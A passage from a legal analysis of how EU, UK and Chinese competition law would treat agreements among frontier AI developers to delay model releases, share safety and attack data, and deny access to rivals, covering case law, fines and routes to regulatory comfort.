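On July 8, 2021, the Commission found that the carmakers had limited technical development, which was a restriction of competition by object. Customers care how clean a car is and how often they must refill it, so the companies should have competed on both. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million. Because this was the first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development, the Commission reduced all the fines by 20%. The companies admitted the infringement in a settlement, and no EU court has reviewed the reasoning.

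The release-delay agreement resembles this cartel in several ways. Competitors with a better product would agree not to offer it for a time, and each would know it could wait without losing customers to the others. The agreement would probably also come out of meetings between technical staff, who may not think they are discussing competition.

The carmakers held back a feature that would have protected the public, whereas the developers would hold back a product that might endanger it. The developers would also act openly and for 90 days, while the carmakers colluded for over five years. These differences are good reasons to treat the developers more leniently, but their agreement may still be a restriction "by object", because the EU courts do not require a bad motive for that finding.

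In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court of Justice considered a plan by Ireland's ten largest beef processors, whose industry had far too much capacity. They agreed to cut the industry's total capacity by 25%, with the companies that stayed paying others to leave. They argued that they were trying to rescue a failing industry. The Court held that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues legitimate aims, and that the processors could raise those aims only under what is now Article 101(3).

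Some newer authority supports developers. In *Generics (UK)* (2020), the Court of Justice accepted that an agreement's benefits to competition are part of its context, and can prevent a finding of restriction by object if they are significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt. The Horizontal Guidelines take a similar approach to sustainability agreements. If the companies substantiate that an agreement's main object is sustainability, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects.

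Advocate General Emiliou took a similar view in *Tondela*, a case about Portuguese football clubs that agreed not to hire players who had ended their contracts because of the pandemic. His 2025 opinion treats such no-poach agreements as not inherently anticompetitive if they are limited in scope and purpose, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Key EU Competition Law Developments*. The opinion does not bind the court. The Commission has been stricter. In June 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a no-poach agreement.

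How the delay is drafted could decide the question. An agreement to hold back a model until it passes a specified test, or until the developer fixes a specified weakness, looks like a product safety rule. The 90-day delay applies whatever the tests show, so a model that proves safe on day 10 still has to wait until day 90. For those 80 days, the agreement looks much more like an ordinary limit on output. The Commission would probably classify the agreement, as currently drafted, as a restriction by object.

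Even if the Commission did not find a restriction by object, it could probably show an anticompetitive effect. Developers compete by releasing more capable models, and customers would get the next model up to three months later than they otherwise would. But an anticompetitive effect would take more work to prove, and the developers could then use a defense that is unavailable for restrictions by object.

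### Public-interest rules after December 2023

That defense comes from *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch bar prohibited partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that this restricted competition but held that the ban did not infringe the treaty, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for lawyers' independence and professional secrecy. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged a suspension for doping. The court applied the same reasoning, asking whether the restriction was inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and proportionate to it, and upheld the anti-doping rules.

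This route would appeal to an AI developer because it does not require proof of economic benefits. Preventing mass-casualty attacks is at least as legitimate an objective as clean sport.

On December 21, 2023, the Court of Justice closed the route for restrictions by object in three judgments about sport:

- *European Superleague Company* concerned rules under which the football bodies FIFA and UEFA could refuse to authorize rival competitions and penalize clubs and players who took part. The rules set no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and the court regarded them as restrictive by object.
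- In *International Skating Union v Commission*, the union had threatened speed skaters with bans, up to life, for competing in unauthorized events. The court confirmed that this was a restriction by object.
- *Royal Antwerp* concerned quotas for locally trained players in football squads. The court left it to a Belgian court to decide whether they restricted competition by object or by effect, and explained which defenses would follow from each answer.

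In each case the court held that the *Wouters* reasoning cannot justify conduct whose object is to restrict competition. The companies or associations must satisfy Article 101(3) instead. An agreement that restricts competition only by effect can still be justified under *Wouters*.

How far four private companies could use that remaining possibility is uncertain. The Dutch bar had regulatory powers under national law, and the swimming federation governed its sport. The reasoning in those cases applies less clearly to a group of market leaders with no public mandate. The court is also strict about necessity when companies rely on safety. In *API* (2014), a body made up largely of industry representatives set minimum charges for Italian road haulage, on the grounds that cheap haulage leads to dangerous driving. The court accepted road safety as a legitimate objective but rejected the minimum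 charges, because rules on speed, working hours and rest periods would protect it more directly. A plaintiff would similarly argue that regulating AI models would protect safety more directly than the companies' agreement.

### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

Article 101(3) is therefore the main defense for a release delay. It can in principle cover any restriction, including a restriction by object, but the companies must prove with convincing arguments and evidence that the agreement meets all four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Each restriction must be indispensable, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

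To defend a delay as technical progress, the developers would have to present safety as a quality of the product and argue that customers get a better model in April than they would have had in January. That argument works only if they use the time to strengthen safeguards, because waiting alone postpones the risk without making the model safer.

If a safety agreement prevented an AI-assisted attack, most of the people it protected would benefit as members of the public, whether or not they subscribed to a chatbot. The Commission once gave such benefits considerable weight. Its 1999 *CECED* decision exempted an agreement by washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were worth more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines, and thought this would give consumers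 a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers saved nothing.

The 2023 Horizontal Guidelines are more cautious. They recognize "collective benefits", which arise for society regardless of how individual consumers value the product. But the companies must show that consumers in the affected market substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or belong to that group. Only the part of the benefit that these consumers receive counts, and it must outweigh the harm they suffer. This is less of an obstacle for AI safety agreements than for many environmental agreements, because a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen would reach European AI users along with everyone else.

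The amount is much harder to prove. Suppose that a 90-day delay costs 100 million European users €30 each, or €3 billion, and that an AI-assisted pandemic would cost them €300 billion. The delay would then have to reduce the probability of the pandemic by at least one percentage point for them to be no worse off. These figures are invented. In a real calculation, economists could estimate the cost of a pandemic from past ones, but they would have no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate how much a short delay reduces the probability of one. An opponent could also cite Anthropic's own warning about less cautious developers catching up.

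The developers must show that the benefit is sufficiently likely, but need not prove it is certain, and they must explain how the agreement produces it. Useful evidence would include independent tests showing that the model helps novices with steps in making a weapon, a list of safeguards that are incomplete at the start of the delay, and tests showing that those safeguards work at the end. Under the guidelines, reports by public authorities and recognized academic organizations are particularly valuable as evidence of collective benefits. A reasoned certificate from a US agency would help here, though more as evidence of the danger than as proof that the delay benefits European consumers.

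Under EU law's precautionary principle, accountable public authorities may restrict a product before scientists have established how dangerous it is. The developers could cite the principle to show that the EU takes uncertain but severe risks seriously, but it does not relieve private companies of the burden of proof under Article 101(3).

### Is a private agreement indispensable?

The developers would first have to explain why each company could not delay its model on its own. They would answer that a company that waits alone loses customers to its rivals, so each will wait only if the others do. The Horizontal Guidelines accept this reasoning for sustainability agreements and call the problem a "first-mover disadvantage". The developers would need evidence of this disadvantage, such as internal plans showing that a company intended to postpone a launch but changed its mind because of a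 rival.

They would then have to explain why regulation is not enough. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Constantin points out that much of what Amodei asked for in September 2026 had been EU law since August 2025. The Commission can also enforce those duties, including by requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If it can keep a dangerous model off the European market itself, a private agreement to do so looks less necessary.

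The developers could reply that the AI Act sets general duties and no common release date, and that European regulators may not learn of a danger until a launch is close. The Horizontal Guidelines allow for agreements that go beyond a legal requirement or meet it at lower cost. Still, the developers would have to justify every term, including the capability threshold, the choice of companies and the full 90-day delay. If safety tests usually take 45 days, the other 45 are not indispensable. Indispensability seems the condition most likely to defeat the agreement as it stands.

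The final condition, that the agreement must not eliminate competition, is easier to meet. The developers would continue to compete on price, service and their existing models, and other companies could still release any model. Under the guidelines, even an agreement across a whole industry can qualify if the parties still compete vigorously on at least one important feature. Temporarily eliminating competition is also acceptable if it has no impact on competition afterward. A single 90-day delay could meet that standard, but a series of delays, renewed whenever a new model crosses the threshold, would be much harder to defend.

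### Sustainability standards and joint research

The guidelines also contain a "soft safe harbor" for sustainability standards, a set of conditions under which the Commission considers appreciable harm to competition unlikely. Any interested competitor must be able to help develop the standard, adoption must be voluntary, and companies must remain free to exceed it. They may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%.

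*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) observed that this is the only soft safe harbor the Commission has written for standards between competitors, and that it covers sustainability. The limitation to sustainability may be less strict than it sounds, because the guidelines define the term to include human rights, resilient infrastructure and other social goals, and their list of examples is explicitly open. A lawyer could argue that preventing AI-assisted attacks belongs on that list.

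The release-delay agreement would have difficulty meeting the other conditions because four companies negotiated it and every signatory has to delay its releases. A published standard for testing dangerous capabilities would meet them much more easily, because any developer could help write it and each would decide for itself when to launch a model that passed.

The EU's 2023 block exemption for research and development automatically exempts joint research, including safety research, by competitors whose combined market share does not exceed 25%, provided, among other things, that all the parties have full access to the results. Four leading developers could easily exceed 25% together, and would then have to assess their project under Article 101 itself. The exemption also excludes agreements that limit output or sales, with narrow exceptions. Developers within the market-share limit could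 use it for a joint program to build better safety tests, but not for a clause postponing their models.

These rules make Hua and Belfield's advice on structure more specific. The Commission took a similar approach in the car emissions case. It told the carmakers that several parts of their cooperation had raised no concern, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and a joint software platform for AdBlue dosing. They could develop these together, as long as each decided how well its own cars would perform.

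### Information sharing and access denial

The **information-sharing agreement** is much safer. A rival cannot normally learn how a company will compete from attackers' network addresses or the details of a security weakness. EU cybersecurity law also encourages companies in important sectors to exchange such data but, unlike the US act of 2015, does not exempt them from competition law.

Safety test results need more care because the Horizontal Guidelines treat an exchange about future product characteristics that matter to consumers as a restriction by object, and cite the car emissions decision. A rival who reads that an unreleased model can write working exploits learns that it may be dangerous, but also how good it is at programming. In *Banco BPN/BIC Português* (2024), the Court of Justice confirmed that an exchange of confidential strategic information can be a restriction by object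 even without a wider cartel.

Developers can reduce this risk by sending results to an independent body that passes on only what others need for security, and by removing model names and launch dates. Staff who receive the data should not decide on products or prices. If a developer still receives a rival's launch date, it should object promptly and keep a record, since the law otherwise presumes that it used the information. With these precautions, the agreement has a good chance of falling outside Article 101(1), and a strong case for exemption under Article 101(3) if it does not.

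The **access-denial agreement** faces an unfavorable precedent. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks had jointly closed the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange competitor that they said was operating in Slovakia without the necessary license. The Court of Justice held that the alleged lack of a license was irrelevant to whether the banks had infringed Article 101, because public authorities are responsible for enforcing the law and the banks could have complained to them. AI developers that jointly closed the accounts of Chinese rivals could expect the same answer, even if those rivals had obtained access by fraud. Each developer may still independently close accounts that break its terms of service.

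### What a mistake could cost

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its total worldwide turnover in the previous business year. For Google, that limit would be based on the turnover of the whole Alphabet group. National competition authorities can also enforce Article 101 and impose fines, but they lose that power over a case once the Commission opens proceedings.

The short duration would reduce only part of a fine. Under its 2006 guidelines, the Commission takes up to 30% of the company's annual related sales in the European Economic Area and multiplies this by the length of the infringement in years. For serious agreements between competitors, including limits on output, it then adds an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of those annual sales, regardless of duration. For a developer with €4 billion of such sales and a rate of 15% for both parts, three months of infringement would account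 for €150 million and the entry fee for €600 million. The Commission can depart from this method, and might do so for a public agreement with a plausible safety purpose.

Customers can also sue for damages. A Commission decision would establish the infringement, and they would then have to prove their loss. Hua and Belfield warned that such claims can be far larger than the original fine, citing a £14 billion action against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million British consumers. The case later settled for £200 million, which suggests treating the sums plaintiffs announce with some caution.

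### Who can give developers comfort?

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. The Commission granted exemptions to airline alliances and an emergency oil-sharing scheme, among others. Regulation 1/2003 abolished the system and left companies to assess their own agreements. National authorities and courts now apply all of Article 101, including the four conditions.

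A company that wrongly concludes its agreement is lawful can be fined even if it followed legal advice. In *Schenker* (2013), freight forwarders had relied on a law firm's opinion and on an Austrian court's decision that their cartel was lawful under national law. The Court of Justice held that neither prevented a fine for infringing EU law.

Constantin concluded that Europe has no waiver to grant. That is correct if a waiver means an individual exemption on request, but the Commission has other ways to reassure companies:

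| Route | Effect on the Commission | Effect on national authorities and courts | Use by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None | None | The normal method since 2004 |
| Informal guidance letter | Can still investigate, but does not normally fine a company that relied on the letter in good faith | Not binding, though likely to be persuasive | First two letters in July 2025 |
| Emergency comfort letter | Signals that it does not intend to act while the companies respect the conditions | Not binding | Issued during the pandemic |
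| Decision that Article 101 does not apply | Formal decision | Cannot rule against it | Never |

An informal guidance letter is the most realistic option. Under a 2022 notice, the Commission may issue one if an agreement raises a new or unresolved question and guidance would be useful, for example because of the agreement's economic importance. The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, but companies can ask about an agreement they plan to make. A joint delay of AI models would surely raise a new enough question. But the Commission can decline to answer, and the notice gives companies no right to a reply by a particular date.

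The Commission's two letters of July 2025 show what kind of cooperation it is comfortable with. One concerned port terminal operators that wanted to cooperate in buying electric equipment, and the other concerned carmakers and a supplier that wanted to negotiate patent licenses together. Both groups were cooperating as buyers, accepted safeguards such as limits on their market share, and did not ask to withhold a product from customers.

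The Commission's response to the pandemic is a better precedent for speed. On April 8, 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug manufacturers. The letter allowed the companies to coordinate production of medicines that hospitals needed for COVID-19 patients. The project had to be open to any willing manufacturer, and the companies had to keep records of their meetings, limit the exchange of sensitive data and avoid discussing prices. AI developers could accept similar conditions. But the drug companies wanted to increase supply during an obvious shortage, whereas the AI developers would be reducing supply because of a danger that had not yet materialized.

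Only a formal decision that Article 101 does not apply would bind national authorities and courts. The Commission can adopt one on its own initiative if the public interest of the EU requires it, so companies may suggest a decision but cannot demand one. A national authority can close its own case, but the Court of Justice held in *Tele2 Polska* (2011) that only the Commission may formally declare that conduct does not infringe EU competition law.

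The Commission is preparing a reform of Regulation 1/2003. It published an evaluation in September 2024 and consulted in 2025, mainly on interim measures, faster procedures and its powers to gather digital evidence. Restoring individual exemptions was not among the main ideas. Member states' governments in the Council would also have to approve any proposal, so developers should plan under the existing rules.

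EU lawmakers could instead write an exemption for AI safety agreements. In 2021 they excluded certain farming agreements on sustainability standards from Article 101(1), and they later let producers ask the Commission for an opinion on whether an agreement qualifies. The standards must exceed legal requirements, and any restriction of competition must be indispensable to achieving them. Unlike a guidance letter, an AI exemption on this model would bind national authorities and courts throughout the EU.

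### The Commission's position in late 2026

In September 2026, the EU's top antitrust enforcer defended competition in AI as a way to mitigate risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official was more open to possible safety collaborations, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about them before deciding whether they were a problem.

Competition gives developers a reason to offer safety if customers value it, and a market with several developers does not depend on the judgment of one. But competition is better at making models reliable for customers than at protecting other people from dangerous models. Buyers would not suffer most of the harm from a biological attack, so they have little reason to pay to prevent one.

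The remark fits the policy of Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition. In June she argued that enforcement should ensure "new entrants can challenge incumbents" (MLex, 2026). On September 14 she added that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). She was speaking about EU regulation in general, but her comment gives no reason to expect the Commission to defer to an American exemption.

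Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was much more sympathetic to the developers two days later. In her State of the Union speech, she promised to arrange talks with the major AI companies about how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). She reasoned that if the people building the technology think it is time to slow down, the EU should think so too. She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

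EU technology policy officials have put the responsibility on the companies. When asked about Amodei's appeal, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier left companies to decide whether to stop developing unsafe models (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Στην πρώτη γραμμή για ασφάλεια και εποπτεία τεχνητής νοημοσύνης, λέει η Κομισιόν*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, told AI companies to keep control of their systems despite relentless competition that pushes them to relax their efforts (Cyprus News Agency, 2026, *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ*). Her remark is close to the developers' own case for coordination and hard to reconcile with the view that competition reduces risk.

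Developers should not treat von der Leyen's speech as permission. EU courts protect a company's reliance on an official assurance only if it was precise, unconditional and from an authorized source, and her promise of talks meets none of these conditions with respect to Article 101. The talks could still give developers a chance to present a draft agreement and request a guidance letter. Constantin noted that when Amodei asked Washington for a waiver in September, nobody had asked Brussels for anything similar.

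## Clearing an agreement with the UK authorities

AI developers cannot get an individual exemption on request in either the UK or the EU. However, British ministers, unlike the European Commission, can remove an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by order, as they did for supermarkets early in the pandemic. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, also promises not to fine companies that discuss certain environmental agreements with it in advance. Neither route appears to have been used for an AI agreement.

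### How UK law now differs from EU law

The Chapter I prohibition and the exemption in section 9 of the Competition Act follow Article 101 closely, and companies relying on the exemption have to prove the same four conditions. The main change since Brexit is in how far EU case law binds British courts and regulators. Under section 60A of the Act, they must avoid inconsistency with EU case law as it stood at the end of 2020, but may depart from it for specified reasons, such as differences between British and European markets. They may consider later EU judgments but need not follow them.

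This gives developers an argument in the UK that they have lost in the EU. The *Wouters* public-interest defense dates from 2002, but the judgments that ruled it out for restrictions by object date from December 2023, so a British court could decline to follow them. It might note that the Court of Justice considered a safety defense in *API* before rejecting it. But a British court would probably find the 2023 reasoning persuasive, and even if it allowed the defense, it would still ask whether safety required the restriction.

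Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, failed on that point. It accepted safety and quality checks on its contractors from only one certification scheme. A rival certifier, Achilles, sued, and in 2019 the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that the rule broke competition law because safety did not require a single scheme. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2020. Four AI developers would similarly have to show that safety required a joint 90-day delay.

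The parties could argue more easily in the UK than in the EU that their agreement is necessary, because the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission restrict a dangerous model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. A private agreement looks more necessary if no British regulator can order a delay. The argument would weaken if Parliament adopted the committee's recommendations.

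UK law on consumer benefits is similar to EU law. Its leading case is *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that benefits to cardholders could not make up for harm to retailers. AI users would overlap with the people a safety agreement protects, but, as under the EU guidelines, only the users' own share of the benefit would count.

The UK's block exemption for research and development is stricter than the EU's for companies competing to invent something new. It covers them only if at least three comparable research efforts exist besides their own. Four leading developers planning joint safety research might struggle to identify three such efforts.

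### Who decides

The CMA investigates agreements and decides whether they break the law. Several sector regulators share its powers in their own industries, including Ofcom, which covers broadcasting, electronic communications and postal services, according to the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026). No sector regulator is responsible for AI models as such, so the CMA would normally handle a safety agreement. The government's AI Security Institute tests models and could supply expert evidence, but it is not a regulator.

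Companies can appeal against an infringement decision to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court that can reconsider the merits and change the fine. The Tribunal and the ordinary courts also hear private claims, which anyone who has suffered loss can bring without waiting for the CMA to act. The CMA therefore cannot give developers complete certainty, even if it strongly supports their agreement.

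### Which penalties could reach a safety agreement?

Fines are a realistic risk. As in the EU, the maximum is 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA starts with up to 30% of the company's annual UK sales in the affected market and multiplies that by the length of the infringement in years, normally counting anything under a year as a full year. A developer with £400 million of such sales and a starting rate of 20% would face £80 million for a 90-day delay, the same as for a 12-month delay, before any adjustments. The CMA can adjust the figure if, for instance, the company cooperated.

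Disqualification of directors is much less likely. A court can ban a director from managing UK companies for up to 15 years if the company broke competition law and the director's conduct makes him or her unfit. A ban would have little effect on an American executive with no role in a British company, but it would matter to the directors of a London subsidiary. The CMA has mostly used this power in secret cartel cases. Directors who took legal advice and published their agreement would have a good argument against disqualification.

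The criminal cartel offense is more worrying as written. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years for agreeing that competitors will fix prices, share markets, rig bids or limit supply in the UK. Since April 2014, prosecutors have not had to prove dishonesty. A joint delay limits supply, so it seems to fit the definition.

Two rules make a prosecution unlikely. If the parties made the agreement abroad, prosecutors must show that someone implemented it at least partly in the UK, a narrower test than the one that now applies to companies under Chapter I. There is also no offense if the arrangements provide for the companies' names, the products affected and the nature of the restriction to be published in advance. A notice in the *London Gazette*, the government's official journal, is enough. Developers making a release-delay agreement should publish one, since it costs very little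 and removes the risk of prison.

**Collective damages claims** may be the hardest risk to control. Since October 2015, once the Tribunal certifies a claim, a representative has been able to sue there for every UK resident in a class who does not opt out. In October 2025, the Tribunal found for a class of iPhone and iPad users who said Apple had abused its dominance and overcharged them in its App Store, with damages of up to £1.5 billion.

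A claim over a release delay would be smaller and harder to prove. If five million British subscribers each paid £20 a month during a three-month delay, they would pay £300 million in total. If the Tribunal decided that they would have paid 10% less without the agreement, their loss would be £30 million.

The subscribers' lawsuit in California suggests that a British claimant would look for evidence in the companies' public statements. The California complaint rests on such statements, including Amodei's and Altman's comments about an antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

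### The open-door policy for green agreements

The CMA has given companies the most reassurance about environmental agreements. Its Green Agreements Guidance of October 12, 2023 explains how competitors may cooperate on environmental goals. A company that is still unsure about its own plan after reading the guidance can ask the CMA for an informal view under an "open-door policy".

According to the CMA's *Draft Sustainability Guidance document* of February 2023, the company should first make its own assessment of the agreement and identify the questions that the guidance does not answer. It then sends the CMA a description and any supporting documents, which can include slides, according to DWF's *CMA publishes guide for businesses seeking informal guidance*. A trade association can apply for a whole industry. The CMA does what it calls a "light touch review", tells the companies about any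 risks, and may suggest changes. It usually publishes a summary for others to follow.

According to Freshfields' *Antitrust & ESG* (2023), the CMA will not fine companies that consulted it about an agreement if it raised no concerns or they resolved the concerns it raised, and it will not seek to disqualify their directors. HSF Kramer's *CMA issues first informal guidance to assist businesses in implementing sustainability agreements* (2023) explains that this protection lasts even if the CMA later decides that the agreement was unlawful. The companies lose the protection if they withheld information that would have made a material difference, and they must keep the agreement under review.

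The promise does not bind private claimants, although the CMA may try to intervene in a lawsuit over an agreement it has reviewed. The promise also does not stop authorities in other countries from imposing fines.

One of the first applicants was the environmental charity WWF-UK. It wanted supermarkets to require the suppliers responsible for at least 80% of their supply-chain emissions to set net-zero targets, up from 50%. In March 2024 the CMA replied that it did not expect to take enforcement action (*Informal guidance on WWF's proposal*, 2024). According to Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers*, there were credible reasons to think that lower emissions could outweigh any harm to competition. The retailers had to go back to the CMA if suppliers gave them credible evidence of serious problems.

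A CMA review from January 2026 is closer to what AI developers might need. The consultancy 3Keel runs a scheme through which companies jointly pay for regenerative farming and other environmental work. The CMA examined who could join, how the scheme used guide prices, and whether 3Keel's role as operator could help members coordinate (the CMA's *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme*). It approved the framework subject to conditions, but left members to assess their own purchasing and selling agreements. An independent body that collected safety test results from competing AI developers would also raise the question of whether its role could help them coordinate.

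### Could the open door extend to AI safety?

At present, developers cannot use the policy for AI safety. Freshfields notes that the policy excludes agreements with broader social aims, whereas the EU's definition of sustainability includes some such aims. The CMA has also been cautious about environmental agreements. It usually counts only benefits to consumers in the affected market, but for climate agreements it counts benefits to all UK consumers. Many respondents asked it to treat biodiversity the same way, and it refused.

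The CMA's reasons for favoring climate agreements would also apply well to AI safety. In the draft guidance, it cited the size of the threat, public concern, and the possibility of devastating and lasting harm to the whole planet. It also recognized the first-mover disadvantage, which the developers would cite as their reason for not slowing down alone.

But the CMA also relied on the UK's binding climate commitments, and expected companies to show that their benefits matched legal requirements or well-established targets. British law has no equivalent for AI. The first gap the Commons committee lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The developers would have to choose their own capability level, and the CMA would have no public standard to judge it against. The CMA would also find the benefit harder to value because, unlike carbon, a small reduction in the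 probability of a biological attack has no market price.

The AI Security Institute could check whether a model is dangerous and whether 90 days would be long enough to fix it. The CMA could then concentrate on competition and consult the Institute on safety, much as it already consults sector regulators about green agreements. The Institute would need access to unreleased models, which it gets only through voluntary cooperation.

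A release delay would also go much further than anything the CMA has approved under the policy, because the AI developers would be asking to withhold their best products. The supermarkets in the WWF-UK case would keep selling groceries, and in the first case, which the Fairtrade Foundation brought, retailers would commit to buying additional bananas, coffee and cocoa.

The guidance covers a closer parallel to the access-denial agreement, in which competitors agree not to sell to customers whose products damage the environment. The CMA thinks such an agreement is unlikely to restrict competition by object, because it mainly affects a different level of the supply chain, but it usually expects an analysis of the agreement's effects. This would help AI developers little, because the Chinese companies they want to exclude are competitors as well as customers.

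The information-sharing agreement has the best prospects and might not need the open-door policy. In a letter of January 20, 2026 to the culture department, the CMA's chief executive wrote that the CMA may help other sectors if there is evidence that legal uncertainty is deterring companies from useful cooperation (Cardell (2026), in *CMA Response to DCMS letter re television and advertising markets*). It had already helped drug manufacturers in November 2023 by publishing a statement that it would not prioritize investigations into certain arrangements for combining their medicines.

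Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members are cautious gives AI companies some of that evidence. If British competition law is also making them cautious, the Forum could ask the CMA for a statement covering the exchange of attack data and safety test results. The statement would protect the companies less than a public-policy exclusion because private claimants could still sue, but this kind of exchange gives them few grounds to do so.

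### Exclusion by ministers

Schedule 3, paragraph 7 of the *Competition Act 1998* lets the Secretary of State make an order excluding an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can cover one particular agreement or every agreement of a given description. It can limit the exclusion to specified circumstances, and can provide that the prohibition never applied. Parliament does not have to pass a new act, though either House can annul the order.

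Ministers used the power several times in 2020. Panic buying had emptied shelves, and the supermarkets wanted to coordinate their response. The groceries order of March 2020 let them agree on purchase limits and opening hours, share stock information and lend each other staff, but not exchange information about costs or prices. They had to notify the Secretary of State of each agreement within 14 days, and the government kept a public register. The exclusion applied retroactively from March 1 and was to last only as long as the disruption. Ministers revoked the order that autumn but introduced another for groceries in January 2021. Other orders covered health services, dairy products and ferries to the Isle of Wight.

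Compared with the July 2026 bill in Congress, the groceries order gave companies more certainty about a narrower range of conduct:

| | UK groceries order, March 2020 | Schiff–Banks bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A minister, under an existing power | Congress, by passing a new law |
| Conduct covered | Listed activities in one industry | Any agreement to limit AI in order to reduce a covered risk |
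| Notice | Within 14 days, on a public register | Before the delay, in confidence |
| What companies must prove | That the agreement fits the order | Good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
| Duration | Until the disruption ended | No limit |

An order naming the release-delay agreement would work much like a US certificate. The developers would know before they started that Chapter I did not apply, and subscribers could not sue them under that chapter. Nobody would need to examine the developers' emails for mixed motives unless the order made purpose a condition. A competitor could still ask a court to review whether the minister had acted lawfully. The order would not cover the cartel offense, which is in a different statute, so the developers should still publish their *Gazette* notice.

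They should also ask for an exclusion from Chapter II, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Ministers granted both exclusions in 2021, when they let the Premier League renew its television contracts for three years without the usual auction, after the league said that the pandemic had caused severe losses throughout English football. Wiggin's *Government publishes Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* records that the league had asked for the order.

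Cardell describes exclusion orders as mostly temporary measures for times of heightened crisis. The developers might have a stronger case if they compared their agreement to older orders about security. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* (2007) excluded agreements on strategic and tactical weapons from both prohibitions. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* (2012) prepared for a possible disruption to fuel supplies, so ministers do not have to wait for an emergency before making an order. The developers could also cite the head of MI5, who warned in October 2026 that hostile actors were interested in using AI to develop biological weapons.

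However, ministers would have to decide that the danger was serious enough to suspend competition law when they had not yet regulated the models themselves. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. The Commons committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable. An exclusion order would satisfy that only if ministers set the capability threshold and the length of the delay themselves, instead of approving the companies' choices.

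### The CMA's position and the push for growth

As of early December 2026, the CMA does not appear to have taken a public position on safety cooperation between AI developers, although OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

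The CMA's recent work on AI has dealt with other problems. The CMA's March blog post *AI and collusion* (2026) is about algorithms that might help companies coordinate prices. On November 24, the day Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) explained how consumer law applies to it. According to Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*, the CMA has also reviewed several partnerships between AI companies under merger rules and cleared them without conditions.

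The CMA's general attitude to cooperation has become friendlier under political pressure. The government replaced the agency's chair in January 2025 and told it in May to give more weight to growth and investment. The CMA responded by taking a less interventionist approach to global mergers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* (2026). In its strategy for 2026 to 2029, the CMA (2025) promised to enable "legitimate, pro-growth business collaboration". Digital technology is one of eight priority sectors for this work, according to Cooley's *UK Competition and Consumer Regulator Sets Key Regulatory Priorities for 2026* (2026).

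That policy helps the information-sharing agreement, since companies are more likely to adopt AI they consider secure, but it could easily count against a release delay. British businesses would wait three months longer for better models, as would start-ups that build products on them. The CMA has promised to target anticompetitive conduct that stops start-ups from growing. The developers could reply that a serious accident would set back adoption by far more than 90 days, and the Commons committee agrees that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. But the developers would need to show that their delay made such an accident less likely, which they would also need to show for a section 9 exemption.

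## Exposure to Chinese competition enforcement

China's competition law expressly prohibits agreements to restrict the development of new technology or to jointly refuse to deal with a company, and an AI safety agreement might do either. It also gives competitors no way to have an agreement approved in advance. A fine might barely affect a developer with no business in China, so the practical risk depends largely on what the developers, their investors and their partners sell there.

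### What the Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits

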